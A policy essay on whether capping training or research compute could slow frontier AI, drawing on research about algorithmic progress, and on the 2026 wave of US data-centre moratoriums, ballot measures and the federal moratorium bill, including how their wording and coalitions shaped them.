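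The 2025 capability scale gives a similar result. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, of which better methods alone would have provided roughly 0.3. GPT-5 scored 1.05 units above GPT-4, a gain that takes about two years at the full rate and three and a half years with better methods alone.

### Whether better methods depend on scale

These calculations assume that a cap on training does not affect progress in methods. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give reasons to doubt this. They trained small language models with and without individual innovations and compared how much compute each version needed. Most innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Combining the changes they had tested reduced it 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold reduction predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

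The largest gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, and it grew with scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the advantage was about 352-fold at the scale of 2023. They attribute 88% of the progress they can explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to this switch and to a better balance between model size and training data.

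On this account, much of the measured progress came from applying a few ideas on ever larger machines, and a cap on training compute would end that part of the progress. For very small models, Gundlach and colleagues put the total improvement at about 76-fold, including rough estimates for better data. This averages about 1.48-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, after ten years under a fixed cap, developers could do with the same compute what would take about 50 times as much with today's methods, compared with 59,000 times if methods improved threefold a year.

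But the experiments were tiny, and Epoch AI points out that the results rely on extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or to reason. Recent models have improved without much growth in training compute, and Epoch AI thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

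Algorithmic progress towards a fixed target has also been faster than 1.48 times a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that such progress cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of 700 in seven years. This is about 2.5 times a year, but at a scale far below today's largest training runs.

A cap of 10²⁵ operations would also leave plenty of compute for a new design as important as the transformer. If researchers found one, they could immediately get its full advantage at that scale, so capability might stay nearly level for years and then jump.

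### Whether research needs large experiments

Researchers test their ideas in experiments, so governments could also try to slow progress in methods by capping the compute available for research. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett, who co-wrote MIRI's draft agreement, examines how well this might work. The paper lists 36 pre-training innovations behind two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute the innovations' inventors used.

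A limit of eight H100s, or one equal to the compute that trained GPT-2, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which the 16 chips MIRI would leave unmonitored could in principle repeat in about 42 minutes. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This finding supports MIRI's decision to also propose banning some research.

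Barnett counted only experiments that inventors had published, which leaves out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale, both of which can use a lot of compute. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, says that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A researcher with eight chips might therefore have the right idea but be unable to tell it from the wrong ones.

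The compute used for published innovations has also grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding those that needed very little. If this continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would take about 10²⁴ operations and 1,000 H100s, and a research cap would have more effect. However, researchers had little reason to save compute while it was plentiful. Under a cap, they would probably run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

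*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also finds that some improvements work without much compute, with gains of up to 3.5-fold, but that the largest improvements depend on it. It concludes that export controls on chips may slow AI progress but not fully prevent it.

### When AI systems do the research

A company might soon have thousands of AI researchers sharing the same chips. Whether a cap on research compute would restrain them depends on how far careful thought can replace experiments.

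*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, which measures how readily a company swaps one for the other when their relative prices change. If the elasticity is above 1, extra labour can largely make up for missing compute, but if it is below 1, research eventually stalls without more compute, however many researchers there are.

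The first model gave an elasticity of 2.58. In the second model, experiments have to grow along with the leading models to be useful, and the elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The first result implies that a cap on research compute would fail against a large AI workforce, while the second implies that it would work very well. The data can't settle which is right, because there are only 27 observations and they rest on the assumption that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute.

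Cunningham and colleagues consider what would happen if AI progress began to feed itself. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that speeds up even though human labour and training compute stay constant. Constant training compute is roughly what a cap would produce. In their baseline model, this acceleration happens if

*s* + *rc* > 1

When methods become 1% more efficient, the rate of further discoveries changes directly by *s*% and AI capability rises by *c*%. Each 1% rise in capability increases the rate of discoveries by *r*%. The total effect is *s* + *c* × *r*. If *s* is 0.5, *c* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.6, the total is 0.8 and progress gradually slows. If AI systems became twice as useful in research, *r* would be 1.2 and the total 1.1, so progress would accelerate under the cap.

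Using a different measure of capability, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress will accelerate only if each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index raises research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the current effect at 9% and think it is rising. A shortage of chips for experiments, or for running the AI systems that do research, could still limit the effect. A cap on training runs alone would not restrict either use.

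### Running costs and open models

Under a cap on training, developers can also still let a model reason for longer before it answers. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this improved the first models to do it as much as ten times the pre-training compute would have. On suitable tasks, a model trained at a 10²⁵ cap might therefore perform like an ordinary model trained with 10²⁶. It would use more compute for each answer, so the same chips could serve fewer people, but a laboratory that wanted only a few copies to work as excellent researchers might accept that.

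Open models, whose weights anyone can download, make existing capabilities hard to withdraw. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 model within months, using less training compute. If a cap held the leading companies at their current level, open models would continue to catch up, and any capability the cap permitted would probably become available to everyone.

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train. If the computation needed to match it falls 16-fold a year, another developer could do so with about 6 × 10²⁴ operations a year later and 4 × 10²³ the year after. If governments waited to see the danger before adopting a cap of 10²⁵ operations, they would have less than a year before the cap was too high to prevent this. If the computation needed fell threefold a year, they would have about two years.

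### What a ten-year cap requires

If methods became three times as efficient each year, effective compute under a fixed cap would grow by a factor of 59,049 in ten years. With sixfold annual gains, it would grow by a factor of about 60 million. To keep the ten-year increase below tenfold, methods could improve by a factor of no more than 1.26 a year, or 1.58 to keep it below a hundredfold.

On the 2025 capability scale, a hundredfold increase in compute raises capability by about 0.77 units, or three quarters of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A government might accept that much progress in a decade. With threefold progress in methods, the gain would be about 1.85 units, and with sixfold progress almost 3.

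A cap would therefore hold reasonably well for ten years if the slow rate that Gundlach and colleagues found for very small models also applied at the cap, nobody discovered another advance like the transformer, and AI researchers couldn't make up for missing experiments. The cap would also have to count post-training, and developers would have to gain little from longer reasoning. Each of these conditions could be met, but a government that relied on all of them for ten years would be taking a large risk.

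### What inspectors can check

Inspectors can check hardware far more easily than they can check what people do with it, because few factories make advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide. At a known site, they can compare the company's records with its electricity use and the number of chips there. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors also work alongside the staff and question them. It compares hiding a training run from these inspectors to taking off from an airport without the controllers noticing.

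Small sites are much harder to find, because a few dozen chips need no special building and a register of new chips would not include those sold before it began.

The purpose of a computing job is also hard to check. A thousand chips producing computer code might be serving customers or making training data for the next model, and the two can look alike from outside. Larsen and Dean propose verified compute disclosure, an audited accounting of computing use. This would give inspectors more information, but somebody would still have to classify borderline jobs.

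Barnett describes two research caps. A government could give each organisation a monthly budget of operations, such as 10²¹, and have the chips count them. Or it could limit the hardware that an organisation owns, for example to five H100s, using a register and chips that confirm their location. The hardware limit is easier to check, but either cap can fail to stop important research. A cap on operations would not have stopped ZeRO, a technique for training across many chips, which needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s but a negligible number of operations. The transformer's inventors used hardware less than a tenth as fast as one H100, so a hardware limit would not have stopped them.

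### Training runs, research or chips

A cap on training runs is the simplest of these limits, and the evidence suggests it could delay AI by several years. It suits a government that wants a few years for safety research and is willing to lower the cap as methods improve. It is poorly suited to lasting decades, and it is weakest when AI systems improve their own methods, the situation that supporters of a halt fear most.

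A cap on research compute deals with that weakness more directly, but its effect is much less certain. It works well only if experiments are hard to replace. It also requires inspectors to judge what each job is for, and many useful ideas need so few chips that inspectors would never see the work.

The evidence favours controlling the supply of chips if a limit has to last. Training, experiments, AI systems doing research and long reasoning all use the same stock of chips, so inspectors wouldn't have to tell these uses apart. A company would also gain less by cheating and moving chips from one use to another. In Larsen and Dean's example, the company already devotes 64% of its compute to making models more capable. If its total compute could not grow, it could increase that research by only a little over half, even if it stopped serving customers and gave up all safety research.

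A limit on supply is also the least targeted option, because it would make computing more expensive for hospitals as well as for AI laboratories. It would give any country outside the agreement a reason to build its own chip factories. Because chips already in use can run for years, governments would have to impose the limit well before they needed it.

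## Data-centre moratoriums and the framing of limits

When a town refuses a data centre, it slightly limits the supply of computing. In 2026 such refusals did far better in American politics than proposals aimed at AI itself. Many were moratoriums, which suspend permits or construction, usually for a set time. Local supporters talked mainly about electricity bills and water, and much less about superintelligence. If that choice of argument explains their success, people who fear advanced AI could learn from it, but they could also find that they have joined a campaign with different goals.

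### From "dead on arrival" to a governor's promise

In July 2026 Micaela Lara Cadena and three other Democrats in New Mexico's legislature proposed a statewide moratorium on large new data centres. Colleagues told them the idea was "dead on arrival", Lara Cadena recalls in KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). In September Deb Haaland, the Democratic candidate for governor, made a moratorium part of her platform. She is now governor-elect and has promised to sign an executive order on her first day in office.

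Much of the anger came from the south of the state, the site of Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus that will supply computing to Oracle and OpenAI. Nathan Small, who chairs the state House's budget committee, backed the project early on. He now also supports a moratorium, and says his constituents had talked to him about electricity prices and water use.

After residents opposed data centres proposed for Nottingham and Bow, New Hampshire's Republican governor, Kelly Ayotte, who was running for re-election, said in September that she would back a pause. Her call prompted a Republican state senator, Daniel Innis, and a Democratic representative, Thomas Cormen, to file separate moratorium proposals, according to New Hampshire Bulletin's *Lawmakers say push from public, governor behind new batch* (2026). Ayotte's opponent said the governor had changed her position only because it was "politically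 convenient", which Ayotte denied. Lara Cadena similarly fears that her colleagues in New Mexico will lose interest now that the elections are over.

A local need for jobs could still stop a moratorium. Maine's legislature passed an 18-month pause in 2026, but Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it. AP's *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026) explains that the pause would have blocked a data centre in a town that had struggled since its mill closed.

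### Forty-one local votes

On 3 November voters in ten states decided local measures on data centres. Early reports put the number of measures between nearly 40 and 45. The complete tally in National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) is 41, and voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them.

These measures varied widely. In the Midwest, the most common was a cap on electrical demand, typically 25 megawatts. Some measures elsewhere lasted only 180 days. The Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard voted for outright bans, by 76% and 77%, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, as The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports.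 The New Republic counts at least six bans, whereas Rike and Buchanan count at least 17 on large data centres. The counts may differ because of how they classify low caps.

The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement that the local government hold public hearings before approving very large industrial projects. This was one of the mildest measures on any ballot, so voters weren't simply preferring mild limits to severe ones, although one small town's vote shows little beyond that.

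Across all the measures, 77% of voters opposed data-centre development, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, and citizens tend to collect signatures where a project has already made people angry, so the 77% doesn't represent national opinion. It is still impressive if technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1, as the campaign group Data Center Resistance claims.

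### New York's two moratoriums

New York produced two moratoriums in 2026, so some accounts describe a statewide freeze as a fact and others as a possibility. In early June the legislature passed a bill that would stop new state permits for one year for data centres with a peak load above 20 megawatts. It would also require environmental assessments and new electricity and water rates. The New York State Senate's announcement, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*, says the bill would be the nation's first statewide moratorium if the governor signed it.

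Governor Kathy Hochul didn't sign the bill, which her office called complex and said needed more work. Instead, she issued Executive Order No. 62 on 14 July, which has paused state permits for large data centres for up to a year. This made New York the first state with such a moratorium, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). As of 23 November, Hochul had until the end of the year to sign or veto the legislature's stricter bill, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026).

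New York has a statewide freeze, but it is narrow. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) stresses that the order is not a blanket measure. When the company DataBank wanted to expand in Orangetown, its lawyer pointed out that the project's two phases together fell below the order's 50-megawatt threshold. The order did not help the neighbours, but their planning board had just voted unanimously for a deeper environmental review, as Rockland County Business Journal's *Governor Hochul Signs Executive Order Imposing One-Year Moratorium on Large Data Centers* (2026) describes.

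Hochul had used a moratorium before. In 2022 she signed a two-year pause on air permits for fossil-fuel power plants that run cryptocurrency mining (AP, *NY gov signs novel law that limits cryptomining, for now*, 2022). That pause also restricted computing through its energy use. Opponents complained that the law singled out one industry and ignored others that burn fossil fuel.

In May 2026 Hochul said of data centres that "we're not talking about a full-out moratorium". Two months later she had a moratorium, which she promoted aggressively in her re-election campaign. WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026) also describes Empire AI, a research institute in Buffalo with a large supercomputer, which she launched and continues to expand. Expanding Empire AI is consistent with a moratorium meant to protect customers and the grid, but would make little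 sense alongside one meant to slow AI.

### What the federal bill would freeze

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, S. 4214 (U.S. Senate, 2026), on 25 March 2026, six months before his bill to ban superintelligence. Its national moratorium covers two kinds of site. One is any site used to develop or operate AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. The other is any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single server rack. A large weather-forecasting computer could therefore be covered even if it ran no AI, and an AI company's site could be covered at well under 20 megawatts.

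The bill closes two loopholes that weakened the invented ten-year freeze. It counts buildings on adjoining plots as one data centre if the same company controls them, and it freezes upgrades as well as new construction, even where work is already under way. A court might still have to decide whether replacing a broken chip with a newer model counts as an upgrade.

The bill has no end date. The freeze would last until Congress passed one or more laws that:

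- require the federal government to review and approve AI products before release, for the safety of working families, civil rights and "the future of humanity";
- prevent job losses from AI and share the wealth it creates with the American people;
- ensure that new or upgraded data centres don't raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, provide union jobs, and go ahead only where affected communities can approve or reject them.

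One of those laws would also have to explicitly end the freeze. But a later Congress could lift it without meeting any of the conditions, because one Congress can't bind the next.

The export clause would require the Commerce Department to stop sales of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for other large-scale AI use, to countries without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, have laws that include all the listed safeguards, so the ban would initially cover most of the world. But the clause would not require other countries to stop building, so one that quickly adopted comparable laws could import American chips and expand while construction in the United States remained frozen.

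Sanders's bill had no Senate co-sponsors by 21 April, according to Legisletter's *S. 4214* (2026). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, on 24 June with nine co-sponsors, all Democrats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026) shows that the bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and, presumably because of the export clause, to the Foreign Affairs Committee.

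That same week, Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, surprised his party by endorsing a national moratorium. Siegel and Portuondo (2026), in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, wrote on 1 July that the idea remained "radioactive". Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, did not endorse it. On 17 November, after the election, several sitting and newly elected House Democrats held a press conference to demand the moratorium. They included Chellie Pingree of Maine, who is in line to chair a House subcommittee on spending, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The moratorium bill, like the superintelligence bill, will lapse before the new Congress meets in January.

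### Bills, water, jobs and safety

Organisers and officials mostly cited community concerns as reasons for local and state limits. Jamil Davis of Black Voters Matter, who knocked on doors in northern Florida, told Capital B that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time. Hochul spoke of bills, water and noise when she signed her order. National Law Review reported that local voters focused on electrical demand, building size, community input, the terms of local deals and the pace of approvals, and did not list how AI systems might behave among their concerns.

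Davis also calls the siting of data centres an environmental justice issue, because companies choose marginalised and predominantly Black communities. A new electricity tariff wouldn't resolve that complaint, because the people making it want a say in whether polluting buildings go up near them at all. The federal bill's community veto would give them that say.

Supporters and opponents of a moratorium can both say that they are defending jobs. Six of the ten warnings that open the federal bill concern machines replacing workers, and only the last mentions the electricity used by data centres. But data centres also provide jobs, at least during construction, and the hope of an economic revival was enough to defeat Maine's moratorium.

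The federal bill's warnings emphasise safety, citing Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, but its provisions barely address it. The Energy Department would have to publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre, covering at least eleven subjects. These include water, noise, cooling chemicals and wages, but the required eleven don't include the number of chips on the site or the models that run on them. The approval requirement applies to products before release, so a company could keep developing a dangerous model for internal use.

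Published motives may understate the fear of AI, because a voter who fears superintelligence may well vote for a 25-megawatt cap if that is the only measure on the ballot. Campbell, the reporter WAMC interviewed, links the change in public mood partly to whistleblowers and growing concern about AI. Cormen, a retired computer science professor in New Hampshire, says he worries about AI "getting out of control", but his draft moratorium applies to any data centre with a peak demand of at least 20 megawatts, and his companion proposal concerns power supply.

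The polls don't separate these motives either. In an August survey for the news site Heatmap, 75% of people opposed data centres in their own community, but some of them may accept one built farther away. The NBC exit poll, in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, combined the two subjects. It also didn't show how the issue affected their vote, and a voter who wanted more data centres could have given the same answer. The 64% of Americans who said in October that AI was developing too fast may disagree about what the government should do.

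### Whether local freezes slow frontier AI

The effect on frontier AI depends on how much computing a company loses and for how long. If a company's capacity doubles every year, losing 10% of its planned capacity to refusals by towns would put it about eight weeks behind schedule, and losing half would put it a year behind. These figures assume that nothing else changes, but a company short of chips could cut back on serving customers to protect its research.

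New York's freeze probably has almost no effect of this kind. AP notes that the state had not been a destination for the largest data centres. Greenberg Traurig's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting* warns that the order may drive investment elsewhere, though the firm advises developers. If that happens, the freeze will lower demand on New York's grid, but the same models will be produced in another state.

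New Mexico's freeze is the most likely to affect a leading AI company directly, because OpenAI will use Project Jupiter. State Senator Carrie Hamblen describes a moratorium as part of an attempt to stop that project. However, Haaland's promise covers new projects, and state laws often protect developers who already hold permits. Another state senator, Jeff Steinborn, wants strict air and water rules for the site even if they stop the project.

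Refusing new data centres also benefits the owners of existing ones, as the invented freeze did. According to National Law Review, early market commentary points to rising value and possibly higher rents for data centres that are running or fully approved. The largest AI companies can pay those rents more easily than a hospital or a new business can. A patchwork of local bans could therefore reduce access to computing for everyone except the companies whose work alarms people most.

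Developers can also avoid a freeze aimed at electricity prices by supplying their own power. National Law Review suggests that projects with on-site generation may be well placed under the new rules. On-site generation would protect neighbours' bills, but the data centre could be as large as before and might burn diesel or gas next door. A limit on water use has a similar gap, because a centre that cooled its chips with very little water could pass the Kansas test at any size.

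The federal bill is different because it would freeze upgrades as well as construction. If American capacity stopped growing, a company that had expected to double its capacity each year would fall a year further behind its plan with each year of the freeze. The export clause would make it harder to build abroad instead. Chinese companies that use Chinese chips would be unaffected, and improvements in methods would continue. Still, this is the only data-centre moratorium of 2026 that could plausibly slow frontier AI by a lot, and it has very few sponsors.

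### One proposal under several names

Survey researchers can test the effect of a word by randomly dividing a sample and changing only that word. In June 2026 the Siena Research Institute asked New Yorkers about "a one-year moratorium on new permits for large data centers in New York". It could have asked a second group the same question with "pause" in place of "moratorium", and a third group with "ban". The groups would need to be large, because even with 1,000 people in each, chance alone could easily produce a difference of four percentage points.

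Political campaigns have no such control. The measures that succeeded in 2026 differed from those that failed in wording, location, scale and who made the decision, so any claim that wording affected their chances is an inference.

The federal bill offers the most useful comparison because its sponsors described the same text in different ways. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, calls it a "reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity". *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office, calls it a "temporary prohibition" on construction until Congress deals with AI's economic, environmental and safety impacts. At the press conference in November, Pingree talked about energy prices, the grid and pollution. None of these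 descriptions persuaded Congress.

The bill to ban superintelligence had 12 House co-sponsors by early November, slightly more than the nine who joined the data-centre bill at its introduction. The comparison is rough because the dates differ, but the data-centre bill's lack of a large lead suggests that an argument about electricity and water is not enough to make a limit popular with legislators.

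The words are also poor guides to what a measure does.

| Measure | Sites it covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| New York's executive order | Large centres, from 50 megawatts | Up to a year |
| New York legislature's bill, unsigned in late November | Above 20 megawatts at peak | One year |
| Maine's bill, vetoed | Large new centres | 18 months |
| Innis's proposal, New Hampshire | Data centres; details still open | To the end of 2027 |
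| Cormen's proposal, New Hampshire | 20 megawatts or more at peak | To the end of 2028 |
| Kansas local measure | Above 100,000 gallons of water a day | Ten years, unless voters reverse it |
| Haaland's promised order, New Mexico | New large-scale projects | Until the state adopts accountability rules |
| Federal bill | Large-scale AI sites, and most powerful data centres | Until Congress passes the required laws and ends it |

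News articles call most of these limits a moratorium, a pause or a ban, sometimes using more than one of the terms in the same article. New Hampshire Bulletin calls New York's one-year order a ban. WAMC uses both "ban" and "moratorium" for a New York law that keeps toys with AI chatbots off the market for five years. The New Republic's headline says ten states voted to ban data centres, although none held a statewide vote and many of the measures were caps.

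"Pause" suggests that the activity will soon resume, so it makes a freeze with no end date sound milder than it is. "Ban" is clearer about what stops but suggests permanence, so a legislator who expects data centres to return under better rules will probably avoid it. "Moratorium" sounds legal and temporary. Hochul treated a moratorium as the extreme option in May and as a selling point by July, as the public mood changed, so the word itself can't have been much of an obstacle.

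Of these terms, "pace" commits a speaker to the least. Sam Altman and Elon Musk could endorse Amodei's call to pace AI without agreeing to stop anything, and laboratory employees used the same verb in their open letter to ask only for the ability to slow down. A vague word can bring rivals into a discussion that "pause" would have kept them out of, but it also lets them have different ideas of what they have agreed to.

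The LIMITS community has had difficulty persuading people to accept "less". Opponents of data centres avoided this problem by promising people that they could keep something, such as an affordable electricity bill or a say over neighbouring land. The halt and pacing camps have a harder task, because they promise to preserve safety from an event that hasn't happened.

### Labels and comparisons

Opponents of limits call people who want them "Luddites", after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, or "doomers". The first label implies that they hate technology, and the second that they expect AI to destroy humanity. Both let critics attack people's temperament instead of answering their argument, and both damage some campaigns more than others.

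Neither fits the politics of data centres very well. Cormen taught computer science and hopes that AI will create new industries. Innis thinks New Hampshire could eventually benefit from data centres and wants to "green-light some of these things" once the rules protect ratepayers. Small helped bring Project Jupiter to New Mexico. A critic can't easily call these men Luddites, and their objection to paying for a company's power line doesn't depend on predicting the end of the world. People who ask for a halt to superintelligence are more open to criticism on that point, because their case does rest on such a prediction.

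The choice of comparison also affects which objections a proposal meets. Supporters of a halt often compare it to arms control, which conveys how serious they think the danger is and explains why a halt would need inspectors. But arms control requires rivals to sign and comply, so the comparison raises the question of whether China would. President Trump, like the technology companies, argues that state rules on AI give China an advantage.

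A speed limit, one of Amodei's comparisons, sounds more ordinary. Drivers accept speed limits without thinking that cars are evil, and they still get where they are going. The comparison describes less well how AI companies would behave, because police already enforce speed limits on all drivers, and no such authority exists for American and Chinese laboratories.

Supporters of local moratoriums hardly need an analogy, because towns already regulate factory sites and noise, and a vote on a data centre looks like another planning decision. The argument that limits would mean losing the AI race to China is also weak against a small Ohio city's moratorium, but supporters of a national freeze have to answer it. This difference in scale may explain more of the gap between the local victories and the stalled federal bill than wording does. If so, the towns' success would be harder to repeat with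 a limit on frontier AI.

### Agreement on the freeze, disputes about its end

Members of a coalition can support the same moratorium for incompatible reasons until someone has to specify what would end it. Hamblen's group in New Mexico has suggested an 18-month moratorium. Kristina Ortez, who is drafting the rules that would follow, thinks the rulemaking could take 18 to 24 months. The moratorium could therefore expire up to six months before the new rules were ready, and developers could apply under the old rules in the meantime.

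Coalition members also want different replacements. Ortez wants data centres to pay their own energy costs, use clean energy and hire New Mexicans. Crystal Brantley, a Republican state senator, says that, from what she has heard, she could agree to this as a starting point. But Lara Cadena says, "Voters did not ask us for guardrails. Voters don't want data centers." She suspects that House leaders who helped bring Project Jupiter to the state are backing a moratorium to dilute it.

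The second stage can take a long time, as in Illinois, where legislators have been negotiating a 638-page bill on the water, energy and transparency of data centres without a freeze in place. Talks with environmental groups, labour unions and the industry broke down again in the autumn. In CBS News' *Data center inaction* (2026), the bill's House sponsor, Robyn Gabel, is asked what remains unresolved and answers "everything". One dispute is over whether data centres may run diesel generators to stay online. Environmentalists blamed proposals from the unions as well as from the companies.

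If Illinois had frozen construction first, that deadlock would have prolonged the freeze, which would suit residents who want no data centres at all. But builders and unions would have had a strong reason to compromise quickly. The same uncertainty applies to the federal bill, whose conditions offer something to nearly every member of the coalition: labour standards for unions, climate protection for environmentalists and product approval for people worried about AI. Once unions and ratepayers had secured their part, they would have less reason to prolong the freeze for the others.

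A moratorium would be most likely to end without satisfying people who fear superintelligence, because their condition for lifting it is the hardest to meet and the local campaigns hardly mention it. They could ask for a separate law on AI development that would stay in force even if a settlement about electricity allowed construction to resume. But they would have to win votes for that law without being able to promise lower electricity bills.
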